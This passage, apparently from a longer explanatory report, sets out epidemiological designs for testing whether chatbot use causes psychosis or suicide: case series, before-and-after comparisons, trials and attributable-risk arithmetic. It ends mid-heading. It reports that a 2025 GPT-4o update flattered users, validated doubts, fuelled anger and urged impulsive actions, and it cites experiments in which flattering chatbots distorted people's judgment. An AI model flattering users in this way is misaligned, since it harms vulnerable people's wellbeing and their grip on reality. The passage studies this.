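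In the other project, the University of California, San Francisco, is inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, according to UCSF Magazine. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers there and at Stanford University will compare the logs with patients' histories and treatment records. They hope to find markers of a mental health crisis that companies could use to restrict access or alert parents. Because everyone in the study is a patient, it cannot show whether heavy users fall ill more often than other people. To begin to answer that question, the researchers could identify the patients in a first episode and ask healthy people of the same age and from the same area to donate their logs too.

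## Comparing people with themselves, and populations before and after a product change

Heavy chatbot users may differ from light users in ways that registers don't record. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each patient with themselves at a different time. They can also compare a whole population before and after a company changes its chatbot. Everyone receives the change, so no user's early symptoms can have caused it.

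### The self-controlled case series

A *self-controlled case series* includes only people who fell ill. Researchers divide each person's record into weeks of intensive use and all other weeks, and check whether the illness began in the intensive weeks more often than expected by chance.

Suppose 1,000 people had a first psychotic episode in 2026, and each of them used a chatbot for more than two hours a day in 8 of the 52 weeks. If the chatbot made no difference, about 154 of the episodes would begin in an intensive week (1,000 × 8/52). If researchers instead found 250, that would be about 31 episodes for each of the 8 intensive weeks and 17 for each of the other 44, a rate ratio of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.1).

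If intensive use multiplies a person's weekly risk by *r*, the chance that their episode began in an intensive week is:

> 8*r* / (8*r* + 44)

The person's own level of risk cancels out because it multiplies every term. Someone who has three relatives with schizophrenia and someone who has none both have a 15% chance if *r* is 1, and a 25% chance if *r* is 1.8. Sex, upbringing and any other trait that stayed the same all year cancel out too.

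*Self-controlled case series methods* (Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker, 2016) describes a study in which an apparent harm disappeared when patients were compared with themselves. Patients on clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, had 1.30 times the rate of heart attacks if they also took a drug that reduces stomach acid. But the patients taking both drugs also died more often of causes unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, which suggested that they were sicker to begin with. When the researchers compared periods with and without the stomach drug in the same patients, the heart attack rate with the drug was 0.75 times the rate without it.

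The method can't use a person who chats for three hours a day all year, because they have no weeks of lighter use to compare, so it would miss a harm that builds up slowly in constant users. And because the study leaves out healthy people, it can estimate relative risk but not incidence.

### Early symptoms and bad weeks

Factors that change during the year do not cancel out. In the example, chance accounts for 154 of the 250 episodes. If early symptoms had led 96 of the 1,000 patients to start long chats shortly before their diagnosis, the rate ratio would be the same even if the chatbot were harmless. A lost job could have the same effect, and so could a course of stimulants before exams, as in one version of Daniel's case.

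Research on antidepressants and suicide attempts shows how hard it is to separate causation from selection, even when people are compared with themselves. *Suicide Behavior Before and After the Start with Antidepressants* reports that patients aged 18 to 24 made 219 attempts per 10,000 person-years in the six months before their first prescription. In the six months after it, the rate was 408 while they were taking the drug and 201 while they were not. The drug may have raised the risk, but young people may also be more likely to take it in their worst weeks. The same could be true of long conversations with a chatbot.

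*Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations* (Man, Coghill and colleagues, 2016) used the design to study psychosis. Methylphenidate is a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Among 20,586 young people in Hong Kong who had received it, 103 had a first recorded episode of psychosis or hallucinations. The rate during treatment was 1.02 times the rate at other times, but the confidence interval (0.53 to 1.97) includes a near doubling.

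In the 90 days *before* treatment, psychotic episodes occurred at 4.64 times the usual rate, and the drug can't have caused those. Man and colleagues suggest that behavioural problems had brought the children to a psychiatrist, who both noticed the psychosis and prescribed the drug. Looking at the rate before treatment is the same check as for the acne drug isotretinoin, but a case series can also apply it to first episodes because it includes people who fell ill before the exposure.

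That check works only if researchers date the illness correctly. Suppose a patient hears a voice in January, begins long chats in February and gets a diagnosis in March. The illness began during intensive use if researchers date it by the diagnosis, but before if they date it by the voice. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) advise in *Core Concepts* against self-controlled designs for diseases with an unclear onset, and the onset of a first psychotic episode is often unclear.

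Manic episodes, suicide attempts and relapses usually have clearer dates. Relapses pose a different problem, because one relapse can make the next more likely. Researchers can avoid this by counting only each person's first relapse during the study, but that works only if fewer than about 10% of the whole group relapse in that time. If a fifth of patients with psychotic disorders relapse each year, as assumed earlier, the study could follow each person for only a few months.

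### When the illness changes later use

A case series also includes the weeks after the illness began, because they help show how often the person normally uses a chatbot. The result is therefore wrong if the illness changes how often they use it.

Suppose the chatbot is harmless, but nobody goes back to intensive use after falling ill, because they are in hospital or their family has taken away the phone. People fall ill halfway through the year on average, so they have about 4 intensive weeks instead of 8. About 154 episodes still begin in those weeks, or 39 a week, compared with 18 a week in the other 48 weeks. The harmless chatbot appears to more than double the risk. Ending each person's record when they fall ill would not help, because the method also requires that the illness does not determine how long the record lasts.

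The table adapts the repairs that Petersen and colleagues list to chatbot use.

| After falling ill | Error in the rate ratio | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive use stops for a few weeks, as during a hospital stay | Too high | Treat the weeks just before each spell of intensive use as a separate period |
| Intensive use rises for a few weeks, as the patient tries to understand what is happening | Too low | The same |
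| Intensive use stops for good | Too high | Use an extended statistical model, or, if people have only one spell, begin each record when it starts |
| The person is more likely to die, which cuts the record short | Either | Repeat the analysis without those who died, or model their survival |

Researchers can look for such problems by plotting how many people fell ill in each week before and after the exposure began. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* reports a dip in hospital admissions in the 28 days before vaccination. Presumably, people who had just been in hospital put off their vaccination. The researchers therefore gave those 28 days their own category.

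This correction can also create an error. Bots and colleagues explain that if the record covers several years, a short delay only moves the exposure to a later date within it. No correction is needed then, and treating the earlier weeks separately makes the estimate too low. They recommend checking the result with a model that allows for the effect of illness on exposure.

### The case-crossover design

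In a *case-crossover* study, researchers compare each person's chatbot use just before the event with their use at an earlier time. They use no data from after the event, which makes the design better suited to studying suicide.

Suppose researchers study 300 people who attempted suicide, comparing the two weeks before each attempt with a two-week period three months earlier. Of these people, 45 used a chatbot intensively only in the two weeks before the attempt, and 30 did so only in the earlier period. The others had the same level of use in both periods, so they don't affect the odds ratio, which is 45/30, or 1.5.

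But chatbot use has been growing quickly, so intensive use would be more common in the later period even if it had no connection with suicide. A *case-time-control* study measures this growth in similar people who did not attempt suicide. If 36 of them used a chatbot intensively only in the later period and 30 only in the earlier one, growth alone gives a ratio of 1.2. Dividing the original ratio of 1.5 by 1.2 gives a corrected ratio of 1.25.

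The correction assumes that use would have grown equally in both groups. If people who were becoming suicidal turned to a chatbot for help, their use grew faster, and the corrected estimate is still too high. Researchers can instead use future patients as controls, since they probably resemble current patients more closely than healthy people do. But someone whose crisis is a year away may have little distress yet, so this probably removes only part of the error.

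### Five days in April 2025

Comparing a population before and after a product change avoids the problem that people choose how much to use the product. Parikh and colleagues describe a company's new safety filters or a new law as *natural experiments*, in which exposure changes for reasons unrelated to any one user's health.

The best-known change of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. All users had it by the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back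 first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the base rates used earlier, about 1,800 of them would have a first psychotic episode and about 820 would die by suicide in any five days.

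The next table shows the smallest increase in first episodes from the update that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting. The figures are for a study in which researchers know the expected number of first episodes exactly and date every episode correctly.

| ChatGPT users in the study | Episodes expected in five days | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million (all users) | 1,820 | 7% |
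| 50 million | 182 | 21% |
| 3 million (about half the population of Denmark) | 11 | About 100% |

Nobody has a worldwide count, so the lower rows are more realistic. The effect would also have to be far larger if it was limited to a few people. If the update raised the risk only for the heaviest 1% of users, who would otherwise have about 18 of the 1,820 episodes, it would have to multiply their risk by more than seven to raise the worldwide total by 7%.

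The extra cases also would not all appear in those five days. A delusion can take weeks to develop, and months can pass before the person sees a doctor. If the update caused 120 extra episodes and doctors diagnosed them over the next three months, they would be too few to detect among about 33,000 others. A study that found no increase would therefore be weak evidence that the update was safe.

The comparison is also less clean than it looks. The version that OpenAI restored may have flattered users too, since the company says it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember earlier chats in the same month, as Morrin and colleagues note. If cases rose in May compared with March, either change could be responsible.

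### Longer interruptions

A permanent change, such as OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o, lets researchers count cases over months instead of days. In a country with three million users, about 800 would have a first episode in a year, enough to detect a change of about 14% between one year and the next. But if GPT-4o had doubled the risk for the 10% who used it most, and its replacement was harmless, the total would fall by only 9%. Losing a model that some users regarded as a companion could also cause distress, so cases might rise briefly even if the model had been dangerous.

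Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Neighbouring countries had no block, so their rates could be used to estimate what would have happened in Italy without one. However, an effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. If two million Italians used ChatGPT, about 44 of them would have a first episode in an ordinary month even if it had no effect, and a doubled risk in a tenth of users would add about four. Some people could also have got around the block or used another chatbot.

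Character.AI's limits on minors apply only to people under 18, so researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are exposed to much the same other influences. Suppose suicide attempts fell from 1,000 to 900 a year in the younger group after the limits began, and from 1,000 to 970 in the older group. The limits can't have caused the drop of 30 in the older group, so they would account for at most about 70 of the 100 fewer attempts in the younger group. Teenagers who gave a false age or moved to another chatbot would make the measured effect smaller.

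Outages last only hours, far too short to study psychosis, but they could test one possible mechanism, lost sleep. If heavy users fall asleep earlier on nights when their chatbot is down, the chatbot has probably been keeping them awake. Phone records could show this within a few weeks, and the test wouldn't depend on anyone falling ill.

### More cases after GPT-4o

Most known cases of AI-associated psychosis date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues report that this is true of 24 of the 28 cases in the Vanderbilt records, and the Human Line accounts cluster in mid-2025. This timing suggests that the model was responsible but does not establish it.

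Growing use could explain the Vanderbilt figure by itself. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. Suppose ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users in the first period and 500 million in the second. The second period would then contain 87% of all use, and if the risk per user stayed constant, we would expect 24 of the 28 cases in that period. These averages are rough guesses, but any realistic figures would put most cases after May 2024.

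Growing awareness would also lead to a rise, because clinicians and families learned what to look for in 2025. The three explanations make different predictions otherwise.

| Explanation | Recorded cases per hour of use | Users of other chatbots | After GPT-4o's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was more harmful | Rise | No change | Fall |
| People used chatbots more | No change | Cases rise in line with use | Cases follow use |
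| People noticed more cases | Rise | Recorded cases rise too | Little change while attention lasts |

The published counts are not enough to fill in this table because they omit hours of use and include too few users of other chatbots to show a separate trend. More than one explanation could also be true, since a flattering model might have harmed people in the same months that the press began looking for such cases.

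### "13 Reasons Why" and youth suicide

Even when a change is sudden and its date is known, its effect can be hard to separate from an existing trend. On 31 March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, examined monthly US suicide figures from 2013 to 2017. They used an *interrupted time series*, estimating the trend and seasonal pattern before the release and looking for a departure from them afterwards.

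Among 10-to-17-year-olds, the suicide rate in April was 29% higher than expected from the earlier pattern (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). A second method, which forecast each month's rate from the preceding years, gave an estimate of 195 extra deaths between April and December. Older age groups showed no significant increase. Bridge and colleagues also found no significant change in homicides, which they used as a negative control outcome.

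Two results did not fit well with the series having caused the increase. Bridge and colleagues had expected a larger effect on girls, because the main character is a girl, but only the increase among boys was statistically significant. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, although the series came out on the last day of that month.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that the forecast had missed a steepening trend. Among young men aged 15 to 19, the suicide rate rose 20% from 2016 to 2017, too much for one television series to explain. After removing a curved trend from the figures for boys, he still found an increase in April, but it was no larger than the one in March. He found no increase over the three months after the release.

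Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) pointed out in their reply, *Formal Comment*, that both of their methods accounted for trend and season, while Romer had left out season. They said that trailers had run throughout March and that Romer had reproduced their main result for April. A separate study had also found an increase, in both sexes. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that their forecasting method allowed only for straight-line trends, and that a trailer was unlikely to have as much effect as the series. Discussion of the series on Twitter had risen in April, and one study found no noticeable rise in suicide-related Google searches before 6 April.

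Romer has the better argument about the 195 deaths. About 137 of them fell between May and December, when an error in the trend had the most time to grow. The published interval of 168 to 222 is also too narrow. About 1,350 young people died by suicide over the full nine months, and even with a perfect forecast, chance can move a number of that size by about 70 in either direction. But his analysis does not show that the series was harmless, because the monthly figures could hide a smaller effect, and he considers an effect on girls possible. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, which reviewed 27 articles about the series, found reports of both harm and benefit and attributed the lack of a firm conclusion about cause to weak methods.

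The same error could easily occur with chatbots. Suppose a region has 100, 104 and 112 first episodes of psychosis in three successive years, and the rise keeps speeding up, reaching 124 in the fourth. The best-fitting straight line through the first three years predicts 117 for the fourth, so a researcher who relied on it would attribute the other seven episodes to a chatbot released that year. Psychosis was already becoming more common among young people in Ontario before ChatGPT, so a curved trend is a realistic possibility.

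### Staggered rollouts and what companies would have to disclose

Researchers can separate a trend from the effect of an update more easily if people receive the update at different times. Suppose a company gives it to ten million users in January, another ten million in April and a third ten million in July. At the pooled rate, each group would have about 665 first episodes every three months. A wave of headlines that raises the number of diagnoses should raise it in all three groups at once, whereas a harmful update should increase episodes in the first group from January, the second from April and the third from July.

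An update that raised the risk by 10% would add about 67 episodes to a group in three months, but chance could easily move the total by 50. An increase in one group would not be convincing, so the company would need to see increases in three groups, in the order they received the update. The groups also have to be comparable. If the first is the United States and the last is India, publicity and hospital care may also change at different times in the two countries. A company can avoid this problem by choosing the order at random, which turns the rollout into an experiment.

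The April 2025 update was only slightly staggered. It reached everyone within about two days, and the rollback reached free users less than a day before it was due to reach paying users. Paying users probably also chat more, so they would be a poor comparison group.

Outside researchers would need to know when each group of users received each version, and how the versions differed in traits such as agreeableness. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the April update and that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, but researchers would also need the usage figures described earlier, broken down by day as well as by age, country and version. Parikh and colleagues propose registries of AI exposure, similar to the systems that track the side effects of medicines. These registries could hold the usage figures.

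Health services would have to provide figures at least as detailed. Romer wanted weekly suicide counts because monthly counts could not separate the end of March from April, and studying an update that lasted five days would require the date of each patient's first symptoms. Researchers should also choose which updates to study before they see these data. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Testing each for an effect on psychosis and on suicide, in two age groups, would take 20 tests, and at the usual threshold one would probably appear significant even if every update was harmless.

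## Running randomised experiments

A company that rolls out an update in random order is running a *randomised experiment*, in which chance decides who gets which exposure. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether Daniel spent the spring with a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. His prodrome, family history and stimulants could not have influenced the toss. If researchers toss a coin for each of many thousands of people, both groups will contain about the same share of people who are already falling ill, including those whose symptoms nobody has measured. This removes confounding and reverse causation without statistical adjustment.

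Randomisation doesn't make psychosis more common. Most trials also last weeks, while an episode can take months to develop, and volunteers may be healthier than the people at risk. Selection can still affect which cases are counted if people who know they have the suspected chatbot report more symptoms, or if those who fall ill drop out.

### Why an ordinary trial is too small

If 1,000 people use a chatbot for four weeks, the expected number of first psychotic episodes at the pooled rate is:

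> 1,000 × 28/365 = 77 person-years
>
> 77 × 26.6/100,000 = 0.02 episodes

If the chatbot multiplied the risk by ten, we would expect 0.2 episodes, and about four in five such trials would still see none. A trial would therefore most likely see no episodes whether the chatbot was harmless or raised the risk tenfold. Detecting a doubled risk takes about 160,000 person-years, the same as in a cohort study. In a four-week trial, that means about two million volunteers.

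### The trials so far

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). After adjustment for time spent talking, people in the voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people in the text groups.

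Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot partly undoes the random assignment, because the chatbot version affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day typing to a chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends six minutes with a more engaging voice, so comparing people who spent equal time no longer compares similar people.

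People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But nobody assigned them to longer use, so this result is as open to confounding and reverse causation as a survey finding would be. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below the two hours that count as intensive use in the earlier examples.

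Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, did include a group without the chatbot. They randomly assigned 486 American students to either Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported a more positive mood than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen slightly more. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups. The students knew which group they were in, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and a third owns shares in it. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and it encourages them to spend time with other people, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of using ChatGPT for hours at night.

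Experiments on flattery are closer to the suspected mechanism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Its users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, found larger effects.

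This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment, but the researchers measured the effect after a single conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion Replika with a non-AI activity over three weeks. It cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, so its design is better for studying attachment than any single-session experiment.

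*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closest to testing model versions over time. The month-long experiment compared versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user against versions that avoided one. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel better in the moment, but had no discernible effect on emotional health after a month (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The estimate is precise, but as in the emulated trial on depression, the average effect can be near zero even if a few people are severely harmed.

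### Getting better without a comparison group

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, for four weeks. The median user's sessions added up to about 84 minutes a day, though the app may have been open but unused for some of that time. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02.

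The study had no control group, and people tend to download such an app when they feel unusually bad. Suppose people like these average 6.0 for life satisfaction in an ordinary month, but signed up when they were at 4.96. Their scores four weeks apart had a correlation of about 0.53, so we would expect about 53% of the shortfall to remain:

> 6.0 − 0.53 × (6.0 − 4.96) = 5.45

That is almost exactly what the study found. The 6.0 is invented, but the example shows that the whole improvement could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Making a randomly chosen half of new users wait four weeks for the app would have tested it.

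The study also measured inflated self-perception by asking users how strongly they agreed that they had special abilities that others did not. The average answer did not change. But a person can have delusions without agreeing with that statement, and the study included only people who completed the survey in week 4, which probably excluded any user who was in a psychiatric ward by then.

### When a belief can stand in for an illness

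Because psychosis is so rare, researchers could instead measure a milder and more common outcome, such as how firmly people hold a false belief. Several experiments show that chatbots can change this. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and its default replies made them more confident in a wrong answer without bringing them closer to the right one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that conversations in which a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, or about a quarter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares people's certainty after ordinary chats, more flattering chats and no chat, which can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of using a chatbot.

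None of these experiments measured psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. No published trial appears to have measured how ordinary chatbots affect delusional conviction in people prone to psychosis.

A substitute outcome is useful only if changing it also changes the illness. Suppose 2% of people who develop a firm, strange belief on their own have a first psychotic episode within a year, and a trial finds that a flattering chatbot causes 1,000 people to develop such a belief. Applying the 2% rate to them predicts 20 episodes. But many of the people who developed the belief on their own may have done so because they were already falling ill. If the belief does no harm by itself, the 1,000 have only the ordinary risk, and we would expect fewer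 than one episode. The link between belief and illness can still be confounded because the 2% rate comes from people whose beliefs were not randomly assigned.

A trial can also miss a real harm by measuring the wrong outcome. If a chatbot kept people awake until four in the morning without changing their beliefs, a trial that measured only beliefs would find no effect, even if the lost sleep brought on psychosis.

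A false belief can be firm without being a delusion. In the conspiracy experiment, a corrective conversation left one participant believing in "chemtrails" less than at the start, whereas delusions usually persist despite contrary evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, yet a flattering chatbot can still make them confident in something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simulation supports the idea that flattery can cause false beliefs, but it also shows that such beliefs can arise without illness.

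Average changes in belief are a poor guide to rare harm. Arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it had average effects of similar size, but belief shifted by 40 points or more in 7% of people when the argument was for the theory and in 16% when it was against. If only large shifts are dangerous, two chatbots with the same average effect could carry very different risks.

A better substitute for counting psychotic episodes would be a measure closer to the illness. Researchers could follow people who already have mild psychotic symptoms and measure whether their strange beliefs become firmer over several weeks, resist contrary evidence and start to affect their behaviour. Researchers would still need to check that chatbots or treatments that change this measure also change the number of episodes.

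### Two precedents from medicine

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, shows what a trial can add to case reports. In 2009, after reports of serious changes in mood and behaviour, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. It also ordered the makers of varenicline and a second drug, bupropion, to run a large trial. Varenicline's maker, Pfizer, asked the FDA in 2014 to remove the warning, citing pooled trials and observational studies. The agency's advisers voted to wait for the new trial, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*.

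That trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,058 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for another 12. About half had a psychiatric diagnosis. The table shows how many had clinically significant psychiatric side effects, according to the FDA (2016).

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
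| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Unlike the case reports, the trial had a placebo group. Many people in that group had psychiatric problems while trying to quit smoking, so reports about varenicline would have reached the FDA even if the drug were harmless. Among people with a psychiatric diagnosis, the rate of these problems was 2.7 percentage points higher with varenicline than with the placebo, with a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 5.4. The trial therefore ruled out a very large effect in this group but not a moderate one. The FDA's 19 advisers still disagreed, with ten voting to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, as The Hospitalist reports. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 but kept a less prominent one.

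EAGLES could reach a useful answer because it counted a broad range of fairly common problems. It would have been far too small to study first psychotic episodes alone, because at the pooled rate we would expect about one among all 8,058 people in 24 weeks.

Researchers can also study a rare outcome by pooling many trials. The weight-loss versions of GLP-1 drugs, such as Wegovy, carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. A 2023 Reuters review found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour since 2010 in patients taking these or similar drugs, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. Each trial had too few cases to settle the question, so the FDA (2026) combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour,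 or of psychosis. It also compared 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. In January 2026, it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

Pooling would help much less with the chatbot trials done so far. A hundred trials the size of the one by Fang and colleagues would give about 7,500 person-years, with two expected first episodes of psychosis. Future trials could at least record every psychiatric admission, psychotic episode and suicide attempt in the same way, so that researchers can combine the results later.

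### Larger experiments

The next table gives approximate sizes for year-long experiments with an 80% chance of detecting the stated effect. The effects and rates are invented, except for the pooled rate in the first row.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Other group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version raises the risk for all users by 10% | 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 | 29.3 per 100,000 | 6.2 million |
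| All intensive users in one group cut down | 60 first episodes per 100,000 | 30 per 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Intensive users get encouragement to cut down, and 30% do | 60 first episodes per 100,000 | 51 per 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| Patients with a psychotic disorder get a chatbot with better safeguards | 20% relapse | 14% relapse | 600 |

Only a company can run the first experiment, which could assign millions of users at random to different model versions or safeguards, such as a reminder to take a break. The outcomes should come from linked health records, not from the chats. If a less flattering model led people to stop mentioning their strange ideas, the number of flagged conversations would fall even if just as many people were ill. Researchers also shouldn't adjust for hours of use after assignment, because keeping people online longer may be one way a model does harm.

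Researchers can't force people to use a chatbot less, but they can randomly choose who receives encouragement to cut down, such as a daily reminder or a small payment. They then compare *everyone* who received it with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who cut down would bring back selection, since people who are falling ill may find it hardest to stop. In the table, encouragement prevents nine episodes per 100,000 people. If it works only by getting 30% of them to cut down, it prevents 30 episodes per 100,000 among those who do. A reminder that also told people to see a doctor would break this assumption. Even a successful experiment would not show how cutting down would affect people who ignore the encouragement, who may include those at greatest risk.

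The last experiment is much smaller because relapses are common. It would answer a question that matters to patients now, but it would not show whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people.

### Ethics and who could run them

Researchers can offer some vulnerable people a safer chatbot, or help with using chatbots less, and compare them with people who continue as usual. It would be wrong to give vulnerable people a more flattering chatbot to see whether they become psychotic. Everyone should still receive their normal treatment, and an independent board should be able to stop the experiment if one group does worse.

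Short experiments can also limit the risk. In the flattery experiments, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. Research with paranoid patients is possible too. The ISRCTN registration for one treatment trial includes a warning that some of the reading material could provoke paranoia and cause distress. In an earlier feasibility trial, the researchers had measured mood before and after each session.

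Østergaard wants experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use chatbots, according to Aarhus University. In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) call for studies of people with and without a predisposition to psychosis, designed with the help of people who have experienced chatbot psychosis. Such experiments could test mechanisms but would be too small to measure the risk of a first episode.

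Consent is a harder question when experiments run at the scale of a company's user base. Companies already change their models without asking each user, and randomising which users get a planned change first may add little risk. Withholding a safeguard that the company has good reason to think works is much harder to justify. Users should at least know that the research is taking place.

EAGLES offers a model for sharing the work. The FDA required the trial, and the two drug companies paid for it and designed it in consultation with the agency, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Study provides reassuring data on neuropsychiatric side effects of smoking cessation drugs*. The FDA could require the trial because it regulates both drugs. Companies don't need FDA approval to release a general-purpose chatbot, so governments would have to create a similar power or persuade companies to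 take part. Hospitals could run the relapse trial without waiting for this, by recruiting the 1,200 patients themselves and building the safer chatbot on an openly available model.

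## Converting a relative risk into attributable cases, and judging one person's case

Suppose a sound study finds that intensive use raises the incidence of first psychotic episodes by half, a relative risk of 1.5. A health ministry would want to know how many extra cases that means, which is simple arithmetic once we have the inputs. Daniel's family, or a court hearing their lawsuit, would want to know whether his is one of the extra cases, and answering that also requires assumptions that no study can fully check.

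### From a relative risk to a number of cases

The *attributable risk* is the extra incidence among exposed people that the exposure causes. The *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, either among exposed people or in the whole population. If the exposed and unexposed groups would otherwise have had the same incidence, the formulas are:

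> attributable risk = incidence among the exposed − incidence among the unexposed
>
> attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) / RR
>
> attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

RR is the relative risk and *p* is the exposed share of the population. In this example, there are 900 million users, 10% of them use a chatbot intensively, and the pooled base rate is 26.6 per 100,000 person-years.

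1. The 90 million intensive users would have 23,940 first episodes a year if chatbots had no effect.
2. A relative risk of 1.5 raises their incidence from 26.6 to 39.9, so the attributable risk is 13.3 per 100,000.
3. That gives 11,970 extra cases a year (90 million × 13.3 / 100,000).
4. The other 810 million users have 215,460 cases. The total is 251,370, and the extra cases make up 4.8% of it.

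The same effect can sound large or small depending on the measure. Intensive use causes a third of the cases among intensive users, less than 5% of the cases among all users, and about one case per 7,500 intensive users each year.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Extra cases a year | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 4.8% |
| 1.2 billion users instead of 900 million | 16,000 | 4.8% |
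| Base rate of 44.2, as among 18-to-24-year-olds | 20,000 | 4.8% |
| 2% of users are intensive instead of 10% | 2,400 | 1.0% |
| Relative risk of 1.2 | 4,800 | 2.0% |
| Relative risk of 3 | 48,000 | 16.7% |

The number of users and the base rate change the number of extra cases, but not the share of users' cases attributable to chatbot use. The relative risk matters most, because the number of extra cases is proportional to RR − 1. If the true relative risk is 1.25 and confounding raises the estimate to 1.5, the estimated number of extra cases doubles. A study that found a relative risk of 1.5, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.0, is compatible with 2,400 to 24,000 extra cases a year.

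The relative risk and the share of intensive users also have to use the same threshold. A relative risk measured in people who chat for five hours a day would give far too many cases if we applied it to everyone who chats for two.

The population formula needs a correction if intensive users were already at higher risk. Suppose they would have 40 first episodes per 100,000 person-years without intensive use, while everyone else has 26.6. With a relative risk of 1.5, intensive use then causes 18,000 extra cases, or 6.7% of the total, but the formula still gives 4.8%. A safer version multiplies the share of all cases that occur among intensive users (here 20%) by (RR − 1)/RR.

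### Prevented cases

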